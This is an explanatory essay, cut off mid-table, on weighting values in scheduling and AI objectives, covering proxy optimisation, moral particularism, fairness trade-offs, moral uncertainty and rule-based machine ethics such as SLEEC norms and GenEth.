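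The price of one factor can affect what happens to another. Suppose the plant prices an hour of hospital delay at 90 euros and a point of strain at 100 euros. C then has the lowest total cost. If the plant removes strain from the formula, A has the lowest total (2,080 euros against 2,200 for C), and the tubing arrives 12 hours late even though the price of hospital delay hasn't changed.

Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment. In the "balanced" setting for the car-parts production formula, a minute added to the whole plan counts as much as a minute's delay to a single batch. Making ten batches a minute late therefore counts the same as extending the plan by ten minutes. A manager would need a reason to accept that trade-off, however reassuring the setting's name sounds.

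*Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (Hedea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a scheduler that applies the same penalties to every job. It makes a plan and adjusts the starting times as tasks run faster or slower than expected. Hedea acknowledges that life-critical batches, such as vaccines, may deserve priority. Users could give these batches their own weights or deadlines without changing the code, but unless someone does, the scheduler penalizes a late vaccine batch the same as any other late job.

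In Hedea's tests, which used standard artificial scheduling problems, increasing the incentive to finish early reduced the overall rate of lateness only from 33 to 31 percent, but it cut one job's chance of being late from 89 to 7 percent. Even if that job were the vaccines, managers who monitored only the overall rate would barely notice the change.

### Choosing between limits and weights

When factors are weighted, a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If the moulding plant counts each strain point and each hour of delay as 100 euros, it chooses C only if C's lateness cost is below 2,500 euros. If the plant instead forbids any delay to the hospital, it chooses C even when that cost is 22,000 euros.

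Whether a price or a limit is better depends on how much harm the delay would do. If the hospital can borrow tubing from a neighbour, paying 22,000 euros to avoid a 12-hour wait would be hard to defend. If a patient could die without the tubing, a price of 100 euros an hour is far too low, and a limit expresses the plant's duty better. The plant still makes a trade when it uses a limit, because choosing C over B means accepting 800 euros more in penalties and one more point of strain to spare the hospital 12 hours of waiting.

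Hedea tried both approaches to deadlines. In simulations where task times could vary by about 60 percent, the recommended weights still left a 32 percent chance of missing a deadline and made the plan about 4 percent longer. Hard deadlines were guaranteed to be met as long as task times stayed within the expected range, but only because the method set them late enough to allow for the worst case. A job with three tasks that each take two to four hours might finish in six hours, but its deadline has to be 12 hours away, so the guarantee is little use to a hospital that needs its tubing in eight.

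### Running the optimiser

Several schedules can share the best score, but Santa González and colleagues point out that an optimiser typically returns only one. The experts who reviewed the car-parts schedules saw unexplained gaps before some batches, which Nasuta and colleagues traced to ties in the score. In one example, a batch could start up to 1,440 minutes (a full day) later without changing the score. A planner who saw the alternatives might choose one that spares someone a night shift and scores equally well under the factory's own formula.

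Limited computing time can also narrow what the software takes into account. The researchers first tried to plan production and staffing together, but the optimiser often failed to find a workable schedule in a practical time, so they made it schedule the batches first and assign workers afterwards. The software takes strain into account only in the second step, when it can change who does the heavy work but not when the factory makes the heavy parts. A similar system at the moulding plant would choose plan A for its low lateness cost and then look for the best people to bear the strain.

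Ten experts from the car industry rated the scheduler in 16 test sessions. They gave the production plans an average of 8.03 out of 10 and the worker assignments 8.47. They also noticed that the software sometimes moved workers to another line mid-shift, which causes disruption that the formula did not include.

The weights clearly affected the assignments. When the simplest of the three methods was weighted towards resilience instead of preference, the average resilience score rose from 0.36 to 0.47, but average preference fell from 0.60 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that their approach improves fairness compared with baseline methods, but they publish no fairness scores for the schedules and no ratings from the workers who would have to follow them. The results are therefore better evidence that planners would accept the system than that workers would be treated more fairly.

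### What happens to the factors an objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, such as output, rest and training. More of each is better, and each has a lowest possible value. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that increases with some of these attributes and omits the rest. The paper proves that if the machine pursues this objective until it settles on the state that scores highest on it, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

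A machine that maximises output will give workers only the minimum amount of training. If a plan included more than that, cutting a few minutes of training would free those minutes for production and raise output, so the original plan would not maximise output.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They value the site at the sum of these four attributes, but limited resources mean that the squares of the attributes cannot add up to more than 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A machine told to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement would raise these to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

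Reaching the minimum is not always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss can become arbitrarily large. They require compactness, meaning that for any level of value, the states that reach it and respect the resource limits form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They also require that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

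Whether maximising one attribute at the expense of another makes things worse overall can depend on their starting levels. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty. If both start at 2, maximising happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero. The total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If both start at 3, the same process reduces the total from 6 to about 4.25.

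In factories, laws and hard limits set many of these minimums. A legal rest period prevents a scheduler from cutting rest to nothing. But if the objective ignores rest, the theorem gives a reason to expect the scheduler to routinely schedule only the legal minimum.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strict, because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Pursuing a partial objective can do harm in those cases too. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly the harm occurs. It also assumes that every attribute competes for resources, which is not always true in a factory. If tired operators make more faulty parts, letting them rest can increase the number of good parts, even if that number is all the scheduler is designed to maximize.

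Adding the missing attributes may not be enough, because an objective can include everything people care about and still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider the outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and prove that some objective that rewards every attribute leads to whichever of these outcomes people value least.

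Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The moulding plant could make a milder version of this mistake. If it prices a strain point and an hour of hospital delay at 50 euros each, A again has the lowest total, at 2,050 euros against 2,200 for B and 2,450 for C. Cross and colleagues show that such objectives exist but do not estimate how likely anyone is to choose one.

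According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A system with limited abilities can still improve things with a simple objective. A plant that buys a much stronger optimiser should therefore review its old objective, even if that objective has worked well.

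Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which the real goal rises along with the measure from cases in which the goal falls to its minimum, and proposes testing whether the goal and the measure stay correlated as the measure improves. A plant could check this by comparing its highest-scoring schedules with what workers say about those days.

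One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to prevent the machine from changing anything that its objective does not mention. Any gain is then a real improvement, because nothing else has become worse. But it is hard to know what to protect, since the factors most at risk include those nobody thought of.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly, so it always includes the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. A factory could update its objective by reviewing the weights every month and increasing the weight on strain when more people call in sick. That would work less well for harms that appear late or never heal, such as a damaged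 back.

### Weights that people can dispute

People can dispute a written figure more easily than an unwritten habit, which is the best reply to the worry that optimisation reduces people to numbers. Hedea argues that job-specific weights make value choices "explicit rather than implicit". If the moulding plant shows its crew the formula, they can ask why a strain point costs 70 euros instead of 90 and see that the choice between A and B depends on the difference. Planners using the car-parts scheduler can choose from 36 combinations of weights and methods and compare the results.

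Even without a formula, the crew might see from old schedules that a planner always prefers plans like A to plans like B, and work out that the planner values a strain point at less than 80 euros. But they could not tell whether the planner had judged the strain acceptable or had never considered it.

The reply is convincing only if the people affected can see the weights and do something about them. They may also need to examine the schedules. Nasuta and colleagues found that a version of their software that had learned its own method of assigning workers responded less to the resilience setting than the other versions did, so the formula alone would not show the crew what such a system will do. Hedea's scheduler helps by logging each decision with the constraint behind it and the spare time it used, so that an operator can check or override the decision.

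Writing down the weights does not help with a factor that nobody listed. If the software does not count hospital delays, a call from the hospital to say that its tubing is urgent changes nothing unless someone has the authority to alter the plan.

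## Why moral reasons resist a fixed scoring rule

A plant can list every factor that matters, give each a sensible weight and still score some decisions wrongly, because the same factor can count differently from one case to the next. Suppose an operator agrees to work overtime on Saturday. The agreement is a reason to give that operator the shift. But if the operator agreed only because a supervisor threatened to dismiss anyone who refused, the agreement no longer supports the assignment and may even count against it, since the plant would be benefiting from the threat.

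In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason at all in another and a reason against it in a third. He calls this the holism of reasons. Reasons for belief vary in the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. For someone who believes that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. It is then no longer a reason to think the thing is red, even an outweighed one.

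Dancy separates reasons from enabling conditions, which allow something else to be a reason. The absence of a threat is an enabling condition. It is not itself a reason to give the operator the shift, since nobody has threatened most other people in town either, but the agreement is a reason only if there was no threat. Other features can strengthen a reason or cancel it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a remark's humour is a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre, but it may be no reason if the remark is also offensive.

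### Why adding up points fails

An additive scoring rule gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up. Suppose the plant's scheduler gives an operator 3 points for agreeing to overtime and subtracts 4 if a supervisor made a threat.

| Case | Additive score | Score with an interaction term of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, no threat | 3 | 3 |
| Refused, no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed under threat | −1 | −4 |
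| Refused despite a threat | −4 | −4 |

The additive rule penalises threats. But among threatened operators, it still scores those who agreed 3 points higher than those who refused, as if they had agreed freely. Changing the number of points would not help, because the rule would still add the same amount for every agreement, whether or not there was a threat.

An interaction term solves the problem by adding a number to the score only when two features occur together, here agreement and threat. A term of −3 cancels the value of a coerced agreement, and a term of −5 makes the agreement count against the assignment.

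With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs that might interact. Larger groups can interact too. A threat might make no difference, for example, if the operator knew the supervisor had no power to dismiss anyone. A rule with a term for every feature and every combination of features would need 1,048,575 terms. A plant that made 50 overtime decisions a week would take about 400 years to meet every combination once, even if no two decisions were alike. Most of the terms would probably be zero, but somebody would have to work out which were not.

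The plant could instead redefine the feature and award points only for agreeing freely. Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, often defend their principles this way. In Dancy's example, a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise under duress, and so on with no obvious stopping point. Dancy objects that the finished formula only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. This matters to a theory of what reasons are, but a plant that wanted correct verdicts could accept that guarantee. The plant's problem would be practical, because the supervisor who made the threat may also be the person who ticks the box marked "agreed freely".

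Holism therefore rules out additive rules but not fixed rules in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, the ways features enable and defeat each other may themselves follow a pattern. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. That is a holistic rule, and so is the one in the right-hand column of the table.

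Particularists need a stronger claim to rule out every formula. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), they deny that we can give a finite account of when a feature provides a reason or how the reasons in a case combine. Berker thinks this leaves them without a clear idea of what a reason is. They say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, but it is hard to know what that means if nothing can be said about how reasons combine to support a verdict.

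In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity sets out a more moderate position, on which some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems closer to how a carefully run plant would work. An injury that a shift would cause can always count against the shift, even though someone's agreement to it does not always count in its favour.

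### McDowell's case against a moral code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, defends the stronger claim. He follows Aristotle in thinking that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. If people wrote down their moral outlook as a set of rules, however subtle, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without their changing their minds, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

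McDowell argues that a person needs a sense of fairness to be reliably kind. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that somebody else has a right, and indulging those feelings would be wrong. Without a sense of fairness, a person can't reliably recognise such cases. This is a problem for a system that calculates separate scores for kindness and fairness and adds them, because how much someone's feelings should count depends on what fairness requires.

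McDowell also denies that good judgement always consists of weighing. In his view, when courage requires someone to stay, the situation "silences" the danger, so that it is not even an outweighed reason to leave. Similarly, if an operator offers a factory supervisor 50 euros for a better shift, a decent supervisor does not count the money as even a small reason to agree. A rule that gave the money even a tiny weight would favour the operator if the bribe were large enough.

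McDowell thinks that no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance can determine which should come first in every situation. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend, but on another occasion a different concern might rightly come first. The person has to notice which fact matters most in each situation.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the worry that this makes moral judgement arbitrary. A pupil who is told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with this continuation. On McDowell's view, people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no mechanism in the mind guarantees that they will. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, ethics can depend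 on it and still be rational.

That argument defends unwritten judgement better than it defends the claim that nobody could write the judgement down. Calculators add 2 correctly, whatever human understanding of addition depends on. McDowell's case that a moral code is impossible relies mainly on how implausible such a code seems to "an unprejudiced eye". Anyone who has worked under a rulebook will have met cases that support him, but those cases do not show how often a good code would fail. A rule that went wrong once in 10,000 shifts might still be better than a tired supervisor's judgement.

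### Equity and conscience

The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger applies a similar argument to machines in *Ethische KI?* (2022). He accepts that people can program or train systems to follow moral rules, such as prohibitions on lying and stealing, and that such systems can help people make ethical decisions. But a system would follow an unethical rule just as reliably, because it does not know what makes a rule ethical. Kirchschläger thinks translating ethics into code becomes difficult or impossible when rules conflict, and definitely impossible where people need equity and conscience.

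Equity, or *epikeia*, is Aristotle's name for correcting a law where its general wording fails a particular case. Suppose a plant offers well-paid overtime first to whoever has worked the fewest extra hours that month, to share the money fairly, and counts a refusal as a turn. If the offer goes to an operator who is at a funeral and cannot answer, a sensible supervisor would not count that as a refusal, because the rule's writers would have made an exception if they had thought of it. Kirchschläger argues that people must sometimes break a norm to act humanely, without denying that the norm is valid in general. They are also responsible for revising their rules and creating new ones.

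Kirchschläger sees conscience as combining what is objectively required with what a person experiences in a unique encounter with other people. He argues that machines cannot have a conscience, and that they also lack freedom because even a system that learns starts from a first line of code that a human wrote.

The argument from equity is the stronger of the two. It explains why any written rule needs someone with the authority to depart from it. It applies less clearly to language models, which were much weaker when Kirchschläger was writing. A model that reads "I was at my mother's funeral" can recommend an exception that nobody programmed, though only tests can show how reliably it does this. The argument from conscience concerns what a machine is, and a machine without a conscience might still give the same answer as a conscientious person. Its lack of a conscience matters more when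 someone has to take responsibility for breaking the rule. The operator who returns from the funeral can ask the supervisor to justify granting or refusing an exception, and expect the supervisor to care about the answer.

### Patterns that people can learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against uncodifiability in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their example, someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person decides it was right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that it also led to many more deaths. Each time, the person changes the verdict because of facts that anyone could describe without using moral words.

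Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument that the three philosophers build on such responses. People learn words like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. The philosophers argue that people could not do this unless the cases had something in common for them to learn. The common element may be complicated. Some games involve competition and others involve luck or skill, so perhaps no single feature unites them, but they could still share the property of having at least one feature from a list. If moral concepts work like this, a long enough formula could in principle capture them.

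Tsu is not convinced. If the pattern is simple enough for people with limited minds to learn, it is puzzling that nobody has stated it, even for games. If it is too complicated to state, the three philosophers need to explain how anyone learns it. This objection, which Tsu takes from Jay Garfield, has weakened since 2012. Neural networks regularly learn to sort images and sentences in ways that their designers cannot put into words. So failing to state a pattern is poor evidence that there is no pattern to learn, although people and machines may learn different ones.

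Trained models also don't need interaction terms listed by hand. A neural network can learn from examples that agreement raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another, much as McDowell's pupils learn from a few instances and "some surrounding talk". But it can learn an interaction from the plant's records only if the records contain it. If one agreement in 500 follows a threat, 10,000 overtime records will include about 20 such cases. If one operator in 50 is on probation, and probation changes how much the threat matters, the records will probably include no threatened operator who was on probation. A model that got all 20 threatened operators wrong and everyone else right would still be right 99.8 percent of the time.

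The records may not mention the threats either, since supervisors rarely write them down. A language model has an advantage because it has learned about coercion from a lot of other text. It might recognise coercion the first time an operator describes it, but someone has to give the operator the chance to do so.

### Values without a common scale

A fixed scoring rule also runs into difficulty when two values matter a great deal and no exchange rate between them seems correct. Suppose a plant can afford either to soundproof its press hall or to give paid leave to employees with dying relatives. The works council considers both carefully and finds neither better. If the two options were equal, adding 500 euros to the leave fund should make leave the better option. But the council may well still find neither better, which suggests that the options were never equal.

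Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), thinks that many such options can be compared and are "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a dreadful sculptor. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with the dreadful one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. It would be strange if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

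John Broome instead attributes the difficulty to "better than" being vague, as "bald" is. The plant has the same problem on all three accounts. Weights put soundproofing and leave on a single numerical scale, where one must score higher or the two must be equal. When the moulding plant priced a point of worker strain and an hour of hospital delay in euros, its formula had to produce a ranking, whether or not the values had one. Software that scores the leave at 71.3 and the soundproofing at 71.1 will choose the leave, just as it would if the scores were 90 and 20.

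A council that picks the leave because it has to pick something has not judged that leave is worth more, and may reasonably choose differently next year. Its choice therefore doesn't imply a fixed weight, though a defender of weights could say that every choice does. Raz thinks that in such cases reason permits either option and people choose as they wish. Chang thinks they can commit themselves to one option and so help determine what sort of people they are. If so, it matters who chooses, and an engineer who sets the weight in advance takes the choice away from the council without anyone noticing.

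Software can at least reveal these cases if the plant enters the whole range of weights that the council finds reasonable, instead of a single weight. The software can then recommend the leave if it comes out ahead at every weight in the range, and pass the decision to the council if the ranking changes within the range.

### Fairness demands that cannot all be met

Sometimes arithmetic makes values conflict. Suppose a warehouse uses a model to predict which workers will develop back trouble, and moves the workers it flags to lighter jobs with lower pay. A false positive is a worker who loses pay even though their back would have been fine. The warehouse has 100 loaders and 100 packers, and 50 percent of the loaders and 20 percent of the packers will develop back trouble. These percentages are the base rates.

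In each group, the model misses 20 percent of the people who will have trouble, and its precision is 80 percent, meaning 80 percent of the people it flags will have trouble. Among the loaders, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 who will have trouble. Those 40 are 80 percent of its flags, so it also wrongly flags 10 loaders. Since 50 loaders have healthy backs, the false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. Among the packers, it correctly flags 16 of the 20 who will have trouble and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 with healthy backs, a false positive rate of 5 percent.

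Alexandra Chouldechova gives the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Call the base rate p, the precision v and the miss rate m. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags (1 − m)pN. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v false ones, so the number of false flags is (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not have trouble gives the false positive rate:

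false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova used this relationship to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In the data she studied, the recidivism rate was 51 percent among Black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants. Any threshold that made a high score equally reliable for both groups therefore had to give them different false positive rates, different miss rates, or both.

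Moving the threshold for one group can narrow one disparity but widen another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At a common threshold, their false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent, and their miss rates are 28.2 and 52.6 percent. Lowering the threshold for the second group brings both of its error rates close to those of the first. By Chouldechova's formula, however, this reduces precision in the second group from 68.5 percent to about 54 percent, so nearly half of the people flagged in that group are flagged wrongly.

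Some researchers deny that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that unequal rates do not make a given score less reliable for one group than for another. In the warehouse, one flag in five is wrong for both loaders and packers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If the warehouse reclassified 50 office clerks with healthy backs as loaders and the model flagged none of them, the loaders' false positive rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, but the same ten people would still have lost pay.

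These objections are right that a gap in false positive rates does not prove that a model is biased. But ten healthy loaders lost pay, compared with four healthy packers, and the loaders can reasonably object to that whatever the cause. Under the formula, every demand can be satisfied at once only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A supervisor who picked out workers by eye would face the same limit, because it applies to any method of sorting people into two classes. The warehouse has better options outside the formula. It could let the workers it moves keep their old pay, which would remove most of the harm of a false positive, or buy lifting equipment to reduce the loaders' base rate.

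### Choosing under moral uncertainty

An organisation may also be unsure which moral view is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, proposes treating this much like uncertainty about facts. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies how strongly each moral theory supports it by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results. An option's total therefore falls if even an unlikely theory counts it as a serious wrong. For example, a manager who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that secretly filming employees is a grave wrong has a reason to avoid it if the benefit is small.

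The method gives no definite answer when theories use different units and neither specifies how to convert them. Suppose a plant is deciding whether to make fatigue sensors compulsory. On a theory that counts only welfare, compulsory sensors are better by 4 units because they prevent accidents. On a theory of rights, voluntary sensors are better by 5 units because nobody should have to wear one. With 60 percent confidence in the welfare theory and 40 percent in the rights theory, compulsory sensors win by 2.4 to 2.0 if the units are equal. But if one unit of the rights theory equals one and a half units of the welfare theory, voluntary sensors win by 3.0 to 2.4.

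One proposed solution is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of scores across the options. The result then depends on which options are listed, so adding a bad option that nobody would choose can change the winner. Another is to treat each theory's ranking as a vote, which ignores how strongly the theory supports each option. Some theories also treat certain acts as infinitely bad, so even a tiny probability that such a theory is true would determine the decision. A decision-maker who is unsure which of these solutions is right needs a further method for choosing among them.

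The approach is still useful as a check. If compulsory sensors came out ahead at every plausible exchange rate, the people deciding at the plant could stop arguing about theory. If the result depended on the rate, they would need to argue about which rate to use. Software that returned only the winning option would hide that dependence.

### What moral theories cost to compute

Even a complete moral theory might take too long to apply. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. Scoring each ingredient separately and taking the best ones is quick, but it combines sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which most people like separately and few like together. The additive rule fails because the ingredients interact. To be sure of finding the best salad, one has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible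 salads, and imagining one per second would take about 34 years. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of salads, so a machine a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more ingredients in the same time.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Stenseke finds that most of the problems moral theories pose are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, have to compare combinations of actions whose effects are uncertain. People who follow duties have to work out what general rules imply and how other people will respond. Virtue ethics involves learning good conduct from experience, which can require too many examples.

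The results rule out only a perfect program, one guaranteed to find the best answer to every instance of these problems in a realistic time. For some of the problems, no program could do this in any amount of time. For others, the conclusion depends on the conjecture that P does not equal NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The results also concern the worst cases. The moulding plant could simply compare its three plans, and industrial optimisers often find good schedules for problems that are intractable in general. The results don't rule out a machine that makes better decisions than the people it replaces.

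People face the same limits as computers because the problem itself is hard. Computer scientists widely accept that any two reasonable kinds of computing machine, neural networks included, differ in speed by no more than a tractable amount. Even if the human mind is not a computing machine, people do not seem able to search billions of combinations by other means. They consider a few options, rely on habit and accept something good enough. Stenseke suggests that such limits could help determine what a moral theory can reasonably expect of those who follow it. For example, a supervisor with 60 requests for leave would need about 37 billion years to spend one second on each possible combination, so nobody would blame the supervisor for approving a fair one without checking the rest.

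## Building moral judgement into the system

Machines that control trains, factories and care robots often have to act within seconds, so they too must settle for a good-enough decision. Engineers have tried to give such systems some moral judgement by combining fixed rules with forecasts, by inferring principles from cases that ethicists have decided, and by training language models on written descriptions of how they should behave.

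### Controllers that combine rules and forecasts

*Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2021) proposes an "ethical controller" for autonomous trains and factories. The controller takes in events, such as a fire alarm, and the state of the system. A classifier sorts each combination of the two, and the result determines which of three strategies the controller follows.

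If the situation is normal and poses no ethical risk, the controller runs the system as usual, within ordinary safety limits such as a maximum speed. If it recognises a situation that poses an ethical risk, it applies the rules its designers wrote for that situation. When the rules permit several actions, or none, it simulates the options in a digital twin (a computer model of the train or plant) and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If it does not recognise the situation, it has no rules to apply, so it tests a short list of default actions in the digital twin.

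The output is an action. When the controller has relied on forecasts, it also records how it reached the decision. Investigators can use this record to work out who was responsible, and designers can use it to write a rule for next time.

Rules and forecasts make up for each other's weaknesses. A rule makes a decision easier to explain in court, but nobody can write one for every situation, and a rule can omit more than the people who wrote it realise. For example, "Emergency stop in case of fire" does not specify where a burning train should stop, whereas a human driver would avoid stopping in a tunnel or on a high bridge. A controller that uses forecasts can handle unexpected situations, but its choice may depend on how far ahead it forecasts.

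Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated two fires, one on a train in a tunnel and one in a plant.

| Case | Option | Simulated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Train with 90 passengers | Stop immediately | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 6 |
| | Stop 300 metres after the tunnel | 7 |
| Plant with 37 workers | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 9 |
| | Sound the alarm and send workers to the west exit | 5 |
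| | Sound the alarm and send workers to the east exit | 25 |
| | Sound the alarm and send workers to the north exit | 16 |

The train's controller recognises the fire and has a rule for each of the three stopping places, so it compares them and stops at the end of the tunnel. The plant's designers planned for only one fire at a time, so when two start at once, the plant's controller treats the situation as unknown, compares its default actions and sends everyone west.

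The simulation uses very simple models of fire and human behaviour and assumes that every worker obeys. Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking its figures literally, but the figures still show how guidance makes a mistake more harmful. If a faulty sensor sometimes made the controller send everyone east instead of west, the controller would have to choose correctly more than 80 percent of the time to save more people than a plain alarm does.

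The controller can choose only from the actions on its list. In the plant, every guided option sends the whole workforce to one door, although sending people in different areas to different doors might save more of them. The controller also counts only deaths, so it doesn't account for whether a plan kills someone who would otherwise have escaped, a dilemma that any guided evacuation can raise.

Its most serious weakness is the classifier, because situations it labels normal get no ethical consideration. A fire is easy to recognise as an ethical risk, but no sensor would detect anything abnormal when a scheduler messages the same operator for a fourth night in a row.

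Researchers who built earlier systems also concentrated on the ethical reasoning. To establish the facts, they used very simple methods or supplied the facts themselves. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed several of these systems, including an "ethical governor" that vetoes unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons and a "consequence engine" that lets a robot predict when a person is walking into danger. They point out that a simulator can predict a collision but is not much use for detecting a threat to someone's free will.

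### Rules that software can check

Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematics to check how systems behave, have made much progress on the rules themselves. Many now write SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a list of exceptions.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process. Engineers list what the system can sense and do, write rules together with ethicists, lawyers and users, check the rules for conflicts, build them into the system, and verify that the system obeys them. If any stage fails permanently, they cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a positive outcome.

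One example is a care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not agree, it must not call until four minutes have passed. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the consent rule forbids one until the fourth. Software can find this conflict by searching through possible sequences of events, and the engineers can resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute.

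Another check showed that the robot would never call for help if the person on the floor was unconscious, because someone who cannot answer cannot agree. The engineers fixed this by applying the ban only to people who respond, so the robot also needed a way to check for a response, such as asking "Are you okay?" A missing "yes" means something different when a person is unconscious, but the software could detect the problem only because somebody had already specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient.

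In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system can follow such rules while it runs. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through diet and exercise programmes. During training, for example, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the software always chose the response the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

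This is strong evidence that software can obey rules quickly and reliably, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. The test program also supplied the facts, so the robot never had to notice that a patient was in pain. Four academics who had published on SLEEC reviewed the rules, not patients or nurses. Even they disagreed about the purpose of one rule, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One reviewer saw it as a legal requirement, while two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The robot acts the same way on either view, but the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to allow an exception.

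SLEEC rules usually treat a condition as either true or false. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose expressing the rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A robot could then respond differently to slight discomfort than to severe pain, although someone would still have to decide how much pain is enough to end a session.

### Principles learned from expert cases

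Ethicists who cannot agree on a general rule may still agree about particular cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used this idea to build a program that infers principles from cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates the approach with a car that has to decide whether to take control from its driver.

For each case, ethicists compare two actions. They give each action a whole-number score for how well it satisfies each duty at stake, and say which action is better. The program then calculates how much higher or lower the preferred action scores on each duty.

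| Case | Preferred action | Difference on staying in lane | Difference on respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 |

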